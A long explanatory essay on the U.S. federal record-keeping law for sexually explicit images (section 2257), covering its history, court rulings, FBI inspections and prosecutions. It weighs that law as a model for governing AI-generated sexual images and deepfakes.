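# Mandatory record-keeping as a model for governing AI-generated content: lessons from adult-content law

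## What does the adult-content record-keeping law require, and why compare it with generative AI?

Section 2257 of Title 18 of the United States Code is a federal criminal law that requires anyone who produces sexually explicit images of real people to check each performer's identity document, keep a record of the check, and put on every copy the address where an inspector can find the record. Congress enacted it in 1988 to keep children out of pornography. It is a record-keeping regime, meaning a law that makes people create and keep specified records of a lawful activity and attaches a consequence to not having them. Filming consenting adults is generally legal in the United States, but a producer who does so without keeping the required records can be sent to prison.

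Generative AI, software that produces images, video or speech on request, has since created a similar problem, because the lawfulness of some images it produces depends on facts that nobody can see in them. Whether a similar record-keeping duty could govern the most dangerous AI output depends partly on what the 1988 law requires in practice and who must comply with it.

### The performer who might be 17

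Nobody can tell from a picture whether a young-looking performer is 17 or 19, yet that difference determines whether the picture is legal or evidence of a serious crime. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Attorney General United States of America*, a federal appeals court ruling from the Third Circuit, Judge Chagares (2020) traced section 2257, the record-keeping law, to the Attorney General's Commission on Pornography, which issued its final report in 1986. Congress had already banned producing child pornography commercially in 1978 and noncommercially in 1984. The Commission found that producers still sought out young-looking performers, and that police often could not establish whether a performer was a child or an adult who looked like one.

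The Commission thought consumer demand had made this worse. Some producers chose adult women for their slight build, put their hair in ponytails and posed them with toys and teddy bears. The Commission called the result "pseudo child pornography." An officer who watched such a film had to guess whether a performer was 14 or 18, or 17 or 21, and a guess is not enough to prove a criminal case. According to Chagares's summary, the Commission believed effective investigation had become nearly impossible.

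The difficulty of proving performers' ages was one of several obstacles to prosecuting people who made child pornography. According to the Commission's figures, federal child pornography indictments rose quickly after Congress widened the law, from 69 defendants between January 1978 and May 1984 to 103 in roughly the next thirteen months. Cases against producers remained rare. The Commission blamed the difficulty of investigating and proving production, but it also suspected that prosecutors were charging suspected producers with trafficking because trafficking was easier to prove.

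The Commission wanted producers to prove performers' ages because they could do it most easily. A producer meets the performer before the shoot and can ask to see a driver's license, while an investigator sees the finished film, perhaps years later, and may not know the performer's name. The Commission proposed that Congress require signed release forms with proof of age and a notice in each film or magazine giving the location of the forms, and make failure to comply a felony. It wanted the duty to cover wholesalers, retailers and distributors as well as producers.

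The record-keeping requirement fitted the harm only loosely. The Commission also believed that the federal ban had shut down most of the commercial trade in child pornography, and that the abusers who still made such images mostly did so in private, for their own use or for exchange. Such people do not keep records for inspectors. The requirement could still clear up doubtful cases among commercial producers, and it could stop a careless producer from hiring a 17-year-old who claimed to be older.

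### What nobody can see in a generated image

A realistic sexual image made with AI raises the 1986 difficulty in three ways. A viewer cannot tell whether it depicts a real person, whether that person agreed to it, or whether a model or a camera made it. The National Association of Attorneys General wrote in August 2026 that AI tools can turn a single photograph of a child into explicit imagery within seconds, and that even trained viewers can hardly distinguish the result from reality.

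Each of these unknowns affects which law applies, so two files that look alike can lead to different charges or to none. Knowingly sharing a sexual image of a real person without consent is a federal crime under the Take It Down Act of 2025, whether a camera or a model produced it. If the image shows an identifiable child, prosecutors can use the child pornography statutes. If no such child exists, they must use a federal obscenity law, and the association describes one case in which a court dismissed a possession charge under that law because the defendant had the images at home.

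According to the association, users of Grok, the chatbot that the company xAI supplies to the social network X, prompted it to produce an estimated three million sexualized images over eleven days in December 2025 and January 2026. That is roughly three a second, and about 23,000 of the images depicted children. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for child abuse images online, identified 6,310 AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026, up from 4,512 in all of 2025. The charity counts only the images its analysts find, so its figures are a better guide to the trend than to the total.

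In a lawsuit in federal court in New Jersey, a 16-year-old alleges that classmates took photographs she had posted on Instagram, showing her at 14, and ran them through ClothOff, an app that turns pictures of clothed people into realistic nudes. She says nobody asked her for anything. The comparison with pornography is weaker here because a performer covered by section 2257 meets the producer in person and can hand over a driver's license, while the depicted person in a generated image (the real, identifiable person whose likeness appears) may never learn that the image exists.

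Both cases involve a problem of evidence, but they differ in who can easily solve it. A pornography producer can check the performer's age, the fact that matters, on an ID card. A generation service, meaning a business that runs a model on its own computers and returns the output to users, can easily record that its model made an image and when. It has no comparable way to learn whether the woman in an uploaded photograph agreed. It would need a consent record, meaning stored proof that she agreed to this particular image and of who gave the agreement.

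The Commission recommended consent forms, but neither the current statute nor its regulations require them. A producer can comply fully without holding any proof that a performer consented, so the existing law is not a ready-made template for documenting consent, the fact that matters most in a case like ClothOff.

### What a producer has to do

Section 2257 of the U.S. criminal code now covers any book, magazine, film, digital image or other matter that contains images of actual sexually explicit conduct and has a link to interstate or foreign commerce. That link can be met just by using some materials in the work that were once mailed across a state line. Sexually explicit conduct means intercourse, masturbation, bestiality, sadistic or masochistic abuse, or lascivious display of the anus, genitals or pubic area. A companion law, section 2257A, imposes nearly the same duties for simulated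 conduct, which the regulations define as acting that would lead a reasonable viewer to believe the sex was real.

The duty covers every performer, including those nobody could mistake for children. A film with a cast of sixty-year-olds needs the same records as one with a cast of twenty-year-olds. Congress spared producers and inspectors any argument about who looks young, but it also required many records that protect no child.

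The Justice Department's regulations implementing the statute, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Child Protection Restoration and Penalties Enhancement Act of 1990* (2017), require the producer to examine a performer's picture identification card before production. According to the eCFR's *Definitions*, as in force in June 2026, the card must show the performer's photograph, name and date of birth and must be valid on the day of the shoot. It can be a passport, a green card or a driver's license, but it must be issued by a federal, state or local authority in the United States. A foreign government's card counts only when the performer is not a US citizen and both the performer and the producer are outside the United States. For example, a French actress who works for a studio in Los Angeles cannot rely on her French passport.

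The producer then opens a file. It must contain:

- the performer's legal name and date of birth, with a legible copy of the card;
- every other name the performer has ever used, including maiden names, nicknames, aliases and stage names;
- a copy of the image or film itself and, if it is online, its web address;
- the date of original production, which the person who shot the material has to record.

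The producer must take the performer's legal name and birth date from the identification card, but may rely in good faith on what the performer says about any other names.

The law's effectiveness depends mostly on its fussy filing rules. The producer must arrange the records alphabetically or numerically by legal name and cross-reference them to every alias and every title in which the performer appears. An investigator who has only a stage name or a film title can then find the performer's birth date in a few minutes. The producer must keep these records separate from all other business records, on paper or in digital form, for seven years after creating them or last adding to them. A producer who closes the business must keep them for another five years. The records must be open to Justice Department inspectors throughout that time.

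The last duty is to label every copy with a statement of where the records are kept. For a website, "copy" means every page on which a covered image appears. The statement must give a street address, not a post office box, and a producer that is an organization must also name the employee in charge of the records. The statement must be in 12-point type, or type no smaller than the second-largest on the material, and in a color that contrasts with the background. A magazine carries it on the first page after the cover or on the copyright page. A film shows it after the end credits, or within the first minute if it has none. A website may put it behind a link with prescribed wording.

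The statute also bars prosecutors from using the records as evidence against anyone, directly or indirectly, except in cases of child sexual exploitation, obscenity or false information. The Commission had wanted to keep the records out of obscenity cases too, so that producers would be more willing to comply and the law would avoid problems with the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves.

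### Who counts as a producer

Two kinds of producer owe these duties. A primary producer films, photographs, creates or digitizes an image. A secondary producer publishes, duplicates or reissues an image for commercial distribution, puts it on a website, or manages the sexually explicit content of a site. One person can be both. When a company is the producer, its individual employees do not count as producers.

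A secondary producer has usually never met the performer, so the regulations let it accept copies of the primary producer's records, provided that it also records the primary producer's name and address. The copies may omit home addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers, but they must include the number of the identity card. Each new publisher therefore holds its own copy of the proof of age and learns the performer's legal name, which many performers would presumably prefer to keep private.

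The definition excludes photo labs, printers and video duplicators that have no other commercial interest in the material. It also excludes pure distributors, phone companies, internet access providers, search tools, and hosts that store or transmit other people's material without selecting or altering it. A host keeps its exemption if it deletes posts in line with section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what users publish. Some makers of simulated scenes can avoid keeping the detailed files by certifying to the Attorney General that they already collect performers' ages in the ordinary course of business.

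A retailer is not a producer and does not have to keep records, but it commits an offense if it knowingly sells covered material that lacks the label. It does not have to check that the label is accurate or that the records exist. Congress left those checks to the producer and the inspector.

The scheme distinguishes companies that carry images from those that choose or post them, and this distinction is the part most likely to cause trouble with AI. A generation service makes a new image at the request of someone who may then post it anywhere, so it fits neither category. Whether the statute as written covers such a company is a separate legal question.

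### What happens to a producer who does not comply

Failing to keep the records is itself a crime, and the government does not have to show that any performer was under 18. Under the original version of the law, courts presumed that a performer was a minor if the record was missing, unless the defendant proved otherwise. Under the current U.S. Code, a first violation of section 2257 carries up to five years in prison, a fine, or both. A repeat offender faces two to ten years in prison.

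Under the record-keeping law, making false entries, omitting labels and selling unlabeled material are crimes only if done knowingly. The provisions on failing to create or maintain records and on refusing an inspection do not contain the word "knowingly".

Section 2257A has milder penalties. According to the U.S. Code's *Record keeping requirements for simulated sexual conduct*, the usual maximum is one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years when the person broke the rules to conceal the sexual exploitation of a minor, and a second offense of that kind brings two to ten years. Careless record-keeping is therefore punished less severely than suppressing records to hide abuse, whereas Section 2257 has a single scale for both.

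These duties remain law, but in the 2020 ruling Chagares and his colleagues held that the government could not enforce them against ten photographers, educators and other producers who had sued, because the duties applied even to performers aged thirty and over. The court declined to strike down the statutes as a whole.

### One photograph, from the shoot to the website

Suppose a photographer, the "primary producer" under the law, plans a sexually explicit shoot with a 22-year-old who works under a stage name. She hands over her California driver's license before the first picture is taken. The photographer checks the face and birth date, scans the card, and writes down her legal name, her stage name and a nickname she once used online. After the shoot, the photographer adds the date and a copy of the photograph and files everything under her legal name, with cross-references from the other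 two names and the picture's identifying number.

A subscription website buys the photograph. By posting it, the site's owner becomes a secondary producer and needs records too. The photographer sends copies of their records with the performer's home address blacked out and the license number left in. The site files these copies with the photographer's name and address and the web address of the page. On every page where the picture appears, the site links to its compliance statement, which gives the street address where the site keeps its own records.

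The company that rents servers to the site doesn't have to keep records, because it neither chose nor altered the picture. The search engine that leads customers to the page doesn't have to either. If a magazine later reprints the photograph, it needs its own set of copies and its own printed statement. If the site uses the picture again two years later under a new title, it must add the title to the file, and the seven-year retention period starts again.

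An inspector who doubts a performer's age can start from the web page, go to the street address listed there, look up the picture and find a copy of a driver's license showing a birth date. A photographer who never looked at the license has committed a federal crime, even if the performer is 22 and every viewer was entitled to see the picture. If the performer was 17 and showed a convincing forgery, the file will still be complete. The record proves that somebody checked a card, but it is strong evidence of age only to the extent that the card was genuine and belonged to the person in the picture.

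### How the law reached its present form

Congress has written or substantially rewritten the law four times.

- **1988.** Section 2257 becomes law as part of the Child Protection and Obscenity Enforcement Act. It applies to images made after February 6, 1978, and a missing record or label raises the presumption that the performer was a minor.
- **1990.** Congress removes the presumption and makes the failures themselves crimes, with a maximum of two years for a first offense. The starting date moves to November 1, 1990.
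- **2003.** The maximum for a first offense rises to five years and for a repeat to ten. Prosecutors gain the right to use the records in child exploitation and obscenity cases. The phrase "computer generated image" enters the definition of what a producer produces.
- **2006.** The Adam Walsh Child Protection and Safety Act rewrites the definitions, extends the label to every web page, makes it a crime to refuse an inspection, and adds section 2257A. The 2003 phrase disappears, and the text now refers to a "digitally- or computer-manipulated image of an actual human being".

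The U.S. Code's *Record keeping requirements*, current through Public Law 119-73, lists no amendments after the 2006 act, and the regulatory definitions date from 2008. Congress and the Justice Department therefore settled the present wording when manipulating an image meant editing a photograph, well before software could generate a photorealistic person from a text prompt.

### Which AI output is at issue

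A record-keeping duty for AI comparable to Section 2257 would apply to high-risk content, meaning sexual images of real people, sexual images of apparent minors, and deceptive imitations of a person's face or voice. These are the "covered outputs" that would trigger the duty to keep a record. Section 2257 does not cover all photography, and an AI duty would make little sense if it covered every generated logo and landscape.

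Whether a sexual image of a real person is abusive usually depends on consent. An adult performer might license her likeness to a company that generates explicit scenes with it, while a classmate might misuse a girl's holiday photographs in the same way without permission. Only evidence from outside the image can distinguish the licensed scene from the abuse.

AI-generated sexual images of apparent minors are harder to fit into the 1988 pattern. A section 2257 file can show that a performer who looks underage in a photograph is 19. No document could clear a generated image of a child in this way. At most, a record could identify who requested the image or show that a model made it, so that investigators do not spend weeks looking for a victim who does not exist. Someone would also have to decide which generated faces look under 18, a problem Congress avoided in 1988 by covering every performer.

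Deceptive imitation need not be sexual. It includes a cloned voice that begs a grandmother for bail money and a fabricated video of a candidate confessing to a crime. It excludes parody that nobody would take for real and an actor's authorized digital double. The category is difficult to apply when a record would have to be created, because a voice-cloning service delivers the same file whether the customer wants it for an audiobook or a ransom call. A pornography producer, by contrast, knows before the shoot that the law will cover the pictures.

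## Why was the 1988 presumption from missing records struck down?

When Congress enacted section 2257 in 1988, it required producers to keep records but set no penalty for failing to do so. Missing records mattered only if prosecutors charged the producer with a child pornography offense. If they then proved that the performer's records were missing, the law created a rebuttable presumption, treating the performer as a child unless the defense showed otherwise.

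A federal judge in Washington, D.C., blocked the presumption on May 16, 1989, the day before the record-keeping rules were due to take effect, and Congress repealed it the following year. The presumption seems never to have reached a jury. It is still the obvious precedent for an AI law that would treat images without records as abusive, so the judge's reasons matter beyond pornography.

### What a gap in the file would have proved

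One repealed provision, preserved in the notes to the U.S. Code, applied to people charged with producing child pornography. If the defendant had broken any rule on creating or maintaining a performer's records, including a Justice Department regulation, the law presumed that this performer was a minor. If the work lacked the label saying where the records were, the law presumed that every performer in it was a minor. A defendant whose unlabeled film had twelve adult performers would have started the trial with all twelve presumed to be minors.

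Under a second provision, a missing label was enough to raise the presumption against people charged with transporting, mailing or distributing such material. Unlike the first provision, this one was not limited to producers, so a bookseller with no duty to keep records could have faced the presumption because a publisher forgot to print an address.

The presumption covered only age. Prosecutors still had to prove, for instance, that the defendant had made the film and that it showed sexually explicit conduct. But they found age the hardest fact to prove. The D.C. Circuit's *American Library Association v. Barr* (1992), a later appeal in the same litigation, describes the excuses Congress wanted to remove. Distributors could say they had no idea a performer was a child, and producers could say the performer had misled them.

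### The test for a criminal presumption

Due process requires the government to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts limit the use of presumptions in criminal trials because a presumption can shift some of that burden to the defendant.

The 1988 presumption failed a test that the U.S. Supreme Court set in *Leary v. United States* (1969). Customs inspectors had found marijuana in Timothy Leary's car at the Texas border. A federal statute let a jury infer from possession alone that the marijuana had been smuggled into the country and that the possessor knew it, unless he explained his possession to the jury's satisfaction. The Court held that a criminal presumption is unconstitutional unless courts can be confident that the proven fact makes the presumed fact more likely true than false.

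About 79 percent of the marijuana that federal authorities seized between 1962 and 1967 was caught at ports and borders, and the justices accepted that most of the American supply was foreign. They then considered five ways a user might have learned this, such as smuggling the drug himself, hearing it from the seller or recognizing the packaging. They could not establish that a majority of users had learned in any of these ways, so they rejected the inference that users knew the drug was imported. A year later, in *Turner v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an inference that a defendant's heroin had been smuggled, because virtually no heroin was made in the United States.

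*Tot v. United States* (1943), an older case that the *Leary* opinion relied on, is closer to section 2257 because it involved missing records. The government defended a presumption that a gun found on a person with a violent conviction had crossed a state line. It argued that most states banned buying a gun without a record or registration, so the gun had probably come from elsewhere. The justices pointed out that the person might have bought the gun illegally in his own state, or that it might have arrived before the state began regulating guns.

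*Tot* also rejected two arguments that could be made for the 1988 law. The first is convenience, the Pornography Commission's main reason for putting the duty on producers. The defendant usually knows the truth better than the prosecutor does, but the justices held that this counts only if the inference is already sound. The second is that Congress could have made the proved fact a crime, so it should be free to attach a mere presumption to it. The justices disagreed because Congress had not made it a crime.

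### Why the judge found the inference unsound

Nine organizations representing librarians, publishers, photographers, booksellers and others challenged the 1988 law. In *American Library Ass'n v. Thornburgh* (1989), Judge Revercomb of the US District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the record-keeping duties on free-speech grounds and, separately, the presumptions on due-process grounds. He applied the *Leary* test and found that the presumptions created a serious risk of convicting people who had nothing to do with child pornography.

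Revercomb's clearest example was the maiden name, one of the names a producer had to record. Because any omission triggered the presumption, a producer could check a license, correctly record that the performer was 34, forget to ask about her maiden name and face a presumption that she was a child. Revercomb could not tell whether the defendant would be allowed to rebut it with the age in the incomplete file. He assumed that Congress wanted the names so that investigators could trace performers. He hoped that nobody would bring such a case, but he would not uphold a law affecting free expression based on that hope.

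He also considered the photographer who misjudges whether the law applies. Whether it covered a nude could depend on whether the display was lascivious, and people can honestly disagree about that. A photographer who thought a picture fell outside the law would keep no record of the model. If a jury later disagreed, the missing record would count as proof that she was a minor.

Rebutting the presumption could be very hard. Revercomb thought a defendant would often have to find the model and bring her into court with her identification, perhaps years after the shoot. If nobody could find her, the defendant might lose because of the presumption, even if the prosecution had no evidence that she was under 18.

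The US District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that the presumptions would remove a real obstacle for prosecutors but held that this could not justify them. Judge Revercomb noted that even statutory rape and selling alcohol to minors, which traditionally require no proof of a guilty mind, had never carried a presumption that the other person was under age. The comparison is imperfect because police can usually ask a teenager caught buying beer for her birth date, while the performer in an old film may be impossible to trace. He also suggested that prosecutors could use civil forfeiture, which lets the government seize property linked to a crime with less proof than a conviction requires. That suggestion is weaker because the same ruling stopped the government from seizing property before trial without a hearing.

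The judge cited no figures on how often incomplete files concerned children, and there could hardly have been any, because the record-keeping duty had not yet taken effect. His finding seems thinly supported compared with the research in *Leary*, but under the *Leary* test a lack of evidence counts against the presumption. The Supreme Court had struck down the marijuana inference in that case because it could not estimate how many users knew where the drug came from.

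### Why a liar did better than a careless producer

In the free-speech part of the opinion, Revercomb pointed out that the presumption depended on whether the file was complete, with no reliable check on whether it was true. The 1988 act also barred prosecutors from using the records as evidence, directly or indirectly, against anyone. In combination, the two rules gave some strange results:

| What the producer did | Presumption of minority? | What prosecutors could do |
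|---|---|---|
| Recorded truthfully that the performer was 16 | No | They could not use the file to prove her age, and had to show that their other evidence did not come from it |
| Recorded falsely that a 16-year-old was 19 | Only after proving that the file was false | They had to establish her real age independently, and then no longer needed the presumption |
| Recorded the correct age of a 34-year-old but omitted her maiden name | Yes | They could rely on the presumption |
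| Kept no record at all | Yes | They could rely on the presumption |

A producer who faked the whole age check, without meeting the performer, was in much the same position as one who wrote down a false age. Prosecutors would first have to prove that the meeting never took place, which Revercomb thought was about as hard as proving the performer's age.

He probably overstated slightly when he said that a producer with a complete file could face no sanction. The 1990 law allows prosecutors to use the records in cases about false information, and according to the U.S. Code the 1988 provisions on the use of records were substantially the same. A producer who lied could presumably have been charged with giving false information, but investigators would have had to discover the lie without help from the file.

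Revercomb assumed that Congress had barred the use of the records to avoid self-incrimination problems, but observed that the bar greatly weakened the law. Because a truthful record could not be used to convict the person who kept it, the presumption was the only real incentive to keep records, and it worked mainly against people who forgot something.

### Could a jury have ignored the presumption?

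Revercomb did not discuss the distinction between permissive and mandatory presumptions, which matters a great deal in later cases. Jurors may infer one fact from another under a permissive presumption, but they must do so under a mandatory one, at least until the defendant produces evidence against it.

The leading case is *Ulster County v. Allen* (1979). Police stopped a car on the New York Thruway carrying three men and a 16-year-old girl and saw two large loaded handguns sticking out of her handbag. New York law treated a gun in a car as presumptive evidence that everyone in the car possessed it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the men's convictions 5–4 because the trial judge had told the jurors they could disregard the presumption. The jurors seem to have believed him, since on almost identical instructions they convicted all four of possessing the handguns but acquitted them of possessing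 a machine gun and heroin found in the trunk.

The majority held that a permissive presumption must satisfy *Leary* only on the facts of the particular case, as one piece of evidence among others. The standard for mandatory presumptions is stricter. If the prosecution relies on the presumption alone, the proved fact must be enough to establish the presumed one beyond a reasonable doubt. The four dissenters thought the car presumption failed even the more lenient test, because merely riding in a car that contains a gun does not make it likely that a passenger possesses the gun.

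Later cases made mandatory presumptions even riskier for prosecutors. In *Sandstrom v. Montana*, also in 1979, a judge in a homicide trial told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed because the jurors might have taken this as a binding instruction about intent, which the state had to prove. In *Francis v. Franklin* (1985), the Court held that telling jurors a similar presumption could be rebutted did not cure it. A month after Revercomb's ruling, in *Carella v. California* (1989), the Court applied these cases to an instruction that a person "shall be presumed to have embezzled" a vehicle in certain circumstances. It said such instructions undermine the presumption of innocence and take over the jury's job of finding the facts.

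Under Section 2257, a missing record "shall raise a rebuttable presumption" of minority. On its face, this was a mandatory presumption, and the word "rebuttable" would not have saved it after *Francis*. A trial judge might still have softened it when instructing the jury, and the outcome would then have depended on the evidence. The 1988 text gave every missing record the same effect, however weak or strong it was as evidence. A magazine publisher's single mistake in an index of thousands of names would be almost no evidence of anyone's age, but a jury could reasonably infer that a very young-looking performer was a minor if the producer shredded the performer's file on the day the police called.

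### What Congress did instead

The Justice Department appealed but did not defend the whole law. In a letter to the president of the Senate, the Department of Justice (1989) conceded that the law would burden free speech too heavily if it required every publisher of a sexual photograph to contact the model personally. It also gave up applying the duty to images made as far back as 1978. The letter did not mention due process or the presumption.

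Congress changed the law before the appeals court ruled. Senator Strom Thurmond told the Senate in June 1990 that the replacement bill would bring the record-keeping provisions into line with Revercomb's decision. President George H. W. Bush signed it on November 29, 1990. The new law deleted the presumptions for both production and distribution and made record-keeping failures themselves crimes.

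Congress had thus made the proved fact, the failure to keep records, a crime in itself, something the Court in *Tot* said the legislature there had not done. Under the 1988 version, an incomplete file could help convict someone of producing child pornography, which carried up to ten years in prison when Congress first banned it. The new offense carried up to two years, or between two and five for a repeat offender.

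The 1990 record-keeping offense was also much easier to prove. Prosecutors didn't have to show that a performer was underage or, as Judge Sporkin of the US District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *American Library Ass'n v. Barr* (1992), that the defendant knew of the violation. He blocked the 1990 law for images of adults on free-speech grounds, but an appeals court later reversed most of that ruling.

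Congress kept the bar on using the records when it rewrote the law. According to the D.C. Circuit's *American Library Ass'n v. Reno* (1994), the exceptions at that time were prosecutions under section 2257 itself and cases about false information. Prosecutors therefore could not use a truthful record that a performer was 16 to prove child pornography until Congress changed the law in 2003.

### The status of the 1989 ruling

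In February 1992 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the government's appeal on the record-keeping provisions as moot, because the law Revercomb had ruled on no longer existed. It then vacated that part of his judgment, erasing it without deciding whether he was right. The organizations that had won asked the court to leave the ruling in place. Judge Randolph refused, citing the usual practice when a case becomes moot on appeal. The court had made exceptions when a losing party deliberately ended an appeal to get rid of an unfavorable ruling, but Randolph saw no such maneuver in Congress's repair of a law that might have been unconstitutional.

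The due-process ruling therefore binds nobody, and no appeals court decided whether the 1988 presumption was constitutional. A district court's opinion would not have bound other judges even without the vacatur, but it can still persuade them. Three months after the vacatur, Sporkin quoted Revercomb's opinion with approval and repeated his point that the bar on using the records would make prosecutors' work harder. *Leary* and the jury-instruction cases bind every American criminal court, and they are the larger obstacle to any new law that would presume a crime from a missing record.

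Since 1990, the statute has no longer allowed prosecutors to infer from a gap in a producer's records that a performer was under 18. To prove child pornography, they need other evidence of the performer's age. The gap can prove a record-keeping offense, for which the performer's age is irrelevant.

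## How was the law enforced?

Congress made it a crime in 1990 for producers not to have the required records, but no federal agent visited a producer to check them until 2006. According to Calvert and Richards (2008), in *Inside the FBI Inspections of Adult Movie Company Age-Verification Records*, an article built around an interview with the agent who ran the inspections, an injunction blocked enforcement until 1995, and the Clinton administration then did not enforce the law. According to Kernes (2018), in *How Judge Baylson Came To His Conclusion To Strike 2257*, a trade-press account, Attorney General John Ashcroft had to admit to Congress that nobody had ever enforced it. Congress ordered new regulations in 2003, and the Justice Department issued them in 2005. In May 2006, Ashcroft's successor, Alberto Gonzales, asked the FBI to begin regular inspections.

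The FBI carried out 29 of those inspections between July 24, 2006 and September 19, 2007, Baylson (2013) found in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Holder*. This is the best count, and it comes from a federal judge in Philadelphia who heard two of the FBI's supervisors testify. An FBI official told reporters in August 2006 that agents had completed two, according to Government Executive's *FBI official*, but the program was then only a few weeks old. The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association and the lead plaintiff in Baylson's case, says in *Long-Running 2257 Legal Battle Over as FSC Declares Victory* (2021) that agents raided over thirty businesses in 2005 and 2006. That total is close to Baylson's, but the dates cannot be right, because the FBI had no inspection team until the summer of 2006.

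### Eight people and a list of 1,200 producers

The FBI had never done regulatory inspections, the routine visits that other agencies make to drug companies and gun dealers. Supervisory Special Agent Chuck Joyner built the inspection program in Los Angeles in about two months. According to *2257 Program*, a description the FBI published on its website, the field staff consisted of two supervising agents, five retired agents on contract and one part-time technician.

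Before he started, Joyner decided to inspect only primary producers and leave out companies that merely resold their work. He also left out still photographers, publishers of explicit books, makers of erotic nudes, and private people who posted their own videos online. His fellow supervisor, Stephen Lawrence, testified that the FBI could not have listed these private people even if it had wanted to. That left commercial film companies, which Joyner's team found at trade shows, on the internet and through headquarters. The list grew from about 300 names to 1,200.

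A random number generator picked a producer from the list. The team then bought some of its films, two or three from a small company and twenty or thirty from a large one. A contract inspector watched each film, checked the label, captured an image of every performer's face and entered the performers in a spreadsheet by stage name or description. After that, the team went to the address on the label.

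Inspection teams of up to six people arrived in business clothes, normally without warning. Pornographers had "expected guns and battering rams, and we came in with suits and pencils," the FBI's Chip Burrus told reporters. The lead inspector showed his credentials and handed over the spreadsheet, and the inspection covered only the films listed on it. In nearly every case the producer fetched the files. The inspectors copied them, compared the faces on the identity cards with those from the films, and checked the cross-references. One visit lasted from 10:50 in the morning until 5:30, and another took an hour and a quarter.

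Producers usually had about a week to correct mistakes before the final report went to the Justice Department. Joyner told Calvert and Richards that this grace period began by accident. He needed about five days to write up each visit, industry representatives told him they appreciated the extra time, and he made it a rule.

The 29 inspections covered about 2 percent of the companies on the list. Joyner planned slightly more than one every two weeks for 2008, and at that rate a listed company could expect a visit about once every 45 years. He still thought the visits worked. He said owners who had put off their filing because nobody ever checked it were now hiring people to do it, including at companies the FBI had not yet visited. This was his impression from talking to the industry, and nobody measured the effect, but it is plausible because a violation could mean prison.

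### What the inspectors found

Joyner had expected producers to comply fully and was surprised by how few did. According to an FBI document that Baylson relied on, 86 percent of the inspected producers had violated the law in some way, which works out to 25 of the 29. Only one had no records at all.

In an earlier count, which Joyner gave Calvert and Richards in August 2007, four of the 24 companies inspected by then had complied fully, and 17 of the other 20 had corrected everything within a week. Joyner had five more inspections planned outside California for mid-September. If both counts are right, inspectors found violations at all five.

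Baylson described many of the violations as technical and superficial, such as a label that stayed on the screen too briefly or a badly indexed file. The common failures Joyner listed were a little more serious. Most companies had no cross-references at first, some had copies of identity cards on which the face was an ink blot, and a few had no identification for anyone in an entire film. This last failure was more than a technicality, because the producer could not prove any performer's age.

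None of the 24 inspections revealed an underage performer, and Baylson's account of the violations in all 29 includes none either. Two files seemed to show one. In the first, a foreign performer's card gave a birth date in a different calendar, which nobody at the company had converted. When the FBI converted it, the performer appeared to be 16. The explanation was that the performer had lost an identity card and borrowed a younger roommate's. The producer sent someone abroad to film both of them confirming the story, and the FBI accepted it. In the second case, the producer had put the wrong woman's card in the file. Both were false alarms, but they were also record-keeping failures that went unnoticed until an outsider read the files.

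The absence of children in the FBI's sample is some evidence about established film companies but much weaker evidence about pornography as a whole. The FBI drew its sample from businesses that attended trade shows and printed their addresses on their products, and a producer who knowingly used children would be unlikely to do either. Joyner believed that there were underage performers, more probably at internet companies, which his team was only starting to inspect. He would have had to pass any such case to another group because his job was limited to inspections.

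### The Girls Gone Wild case

The first prosecution under section 2257 was of the business behind Girls Gone Wild, a video series known for filming young women on spring break. The case came from an investigation by the FBI's Adult Obscenity Squad in Washington, separate from the inspections. According to the Department of Justice's *‘Girls Gone Wild’ Pleads Guilty In Sexual Exploitation Case* (2006), the business admitted making and selling sexually explicit videos throughout 2002 and part of 2003 while breaking the record-keeping and labeling rules.

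Three defendants settled together:

- **Mantra Films**, a company that produced the videos, pleaded guilty on September 12, 2006 to three counts of failing to keep records and seven of failing to label, each for a different film.
- **MRA Holdings**, a related company, faced ten labeling charges. Prosecutors agreed to drop them after three years if it obeyed the law, cooperated with investigators and gave an outside monitor access to its books and production sites.
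- **Joseph Francis**, who founded and owned both companies, pleaded guilty later that month to two record-keeping counts. The Department of Justice's *“Girls Gone Wild” Founder Joseph Francis Pleads Guilty in Sexual Exploitation Case* (2006) gives his agreed fine as $500,000, the maximum.

Francis and the two companies agreed to pay $2.1 million, including $500,000 from Francis. In December, a federal judge in Florida sentenced Mantra to pay the companies' $1.6 million. The following month, a judge in Los Angeles fined Francis and ordered him to do community service.

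The Department of Justice's *‘Girls Gone Wild’ Company Sentenced to Pay $1.6 Million in Fines* (2006) reports that the companies admitted filming minors in explicit scenes at least twice in 2002, in Panama City, Florida, and putting the scenes on two commercial DVDs. This is the best evidence that careless record-keeping and the exploitation of minors can go together, but it doesn't show that records help to find exploited children, because the companies were punished for not having any records.

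As of June 2007 the inspections themselves had led to no charges. Joyner said the Justice Department was pushing hard to start prosecuting, and that two companies had still not complied after a second inspection. In 2013, 2016 and 2021 the department wrote to Congress about the Free Speech Coalition's lawsuit. Each time it defended the law as a protection for children, but it cited no prosecution and no child whom investigators had found through a producer's files.

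### How the FBI lost its right of entry

The FBI stopped inspecting in September or October 2007, after the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit issued an opinion against the law on free-speech grounds. The Justice Department closed the program in early 2008. The full court later disagreed with the opinion, but the FBI had no plans to revive the program.

The regulations let agents enter a producer's premises without a warrant and barred them from giving advance notice. The Free Speech Coalition and others sued in 2009, partly over these visits. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and a search without a warrant is normally unreasonable.

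The plaintiffs first had to show that the inspections were searches, and Baylson found that they were because agents had entered offices, storerooms and kitchens closed to the public. The agents had photographed a whiteboard with names and phone numbers on it. Six of the 29 inspections took place in people's homes, and at one of these the agents read the files on the tailgates of their cars. Baylson upheld inspections at business premises but ruled that agents could not inspect a home unannounced. The Department of Justice (2013) told Congress that the government accepted the ruling on homes because it still allowed home inspections with notice.

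Two years later the Supreme Court decided *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, which concerned a city rule that hotels keep a guest register and show it to any police officer who asked. The Court struck the rule down because hotel owners could not have a neutral official review a demand before they had to comply or face punishment. The city argued that hotels were a "closely regulated" industry, one whose owners can expect so little privacy that inspectors may not need a warrant. The Court answered that it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

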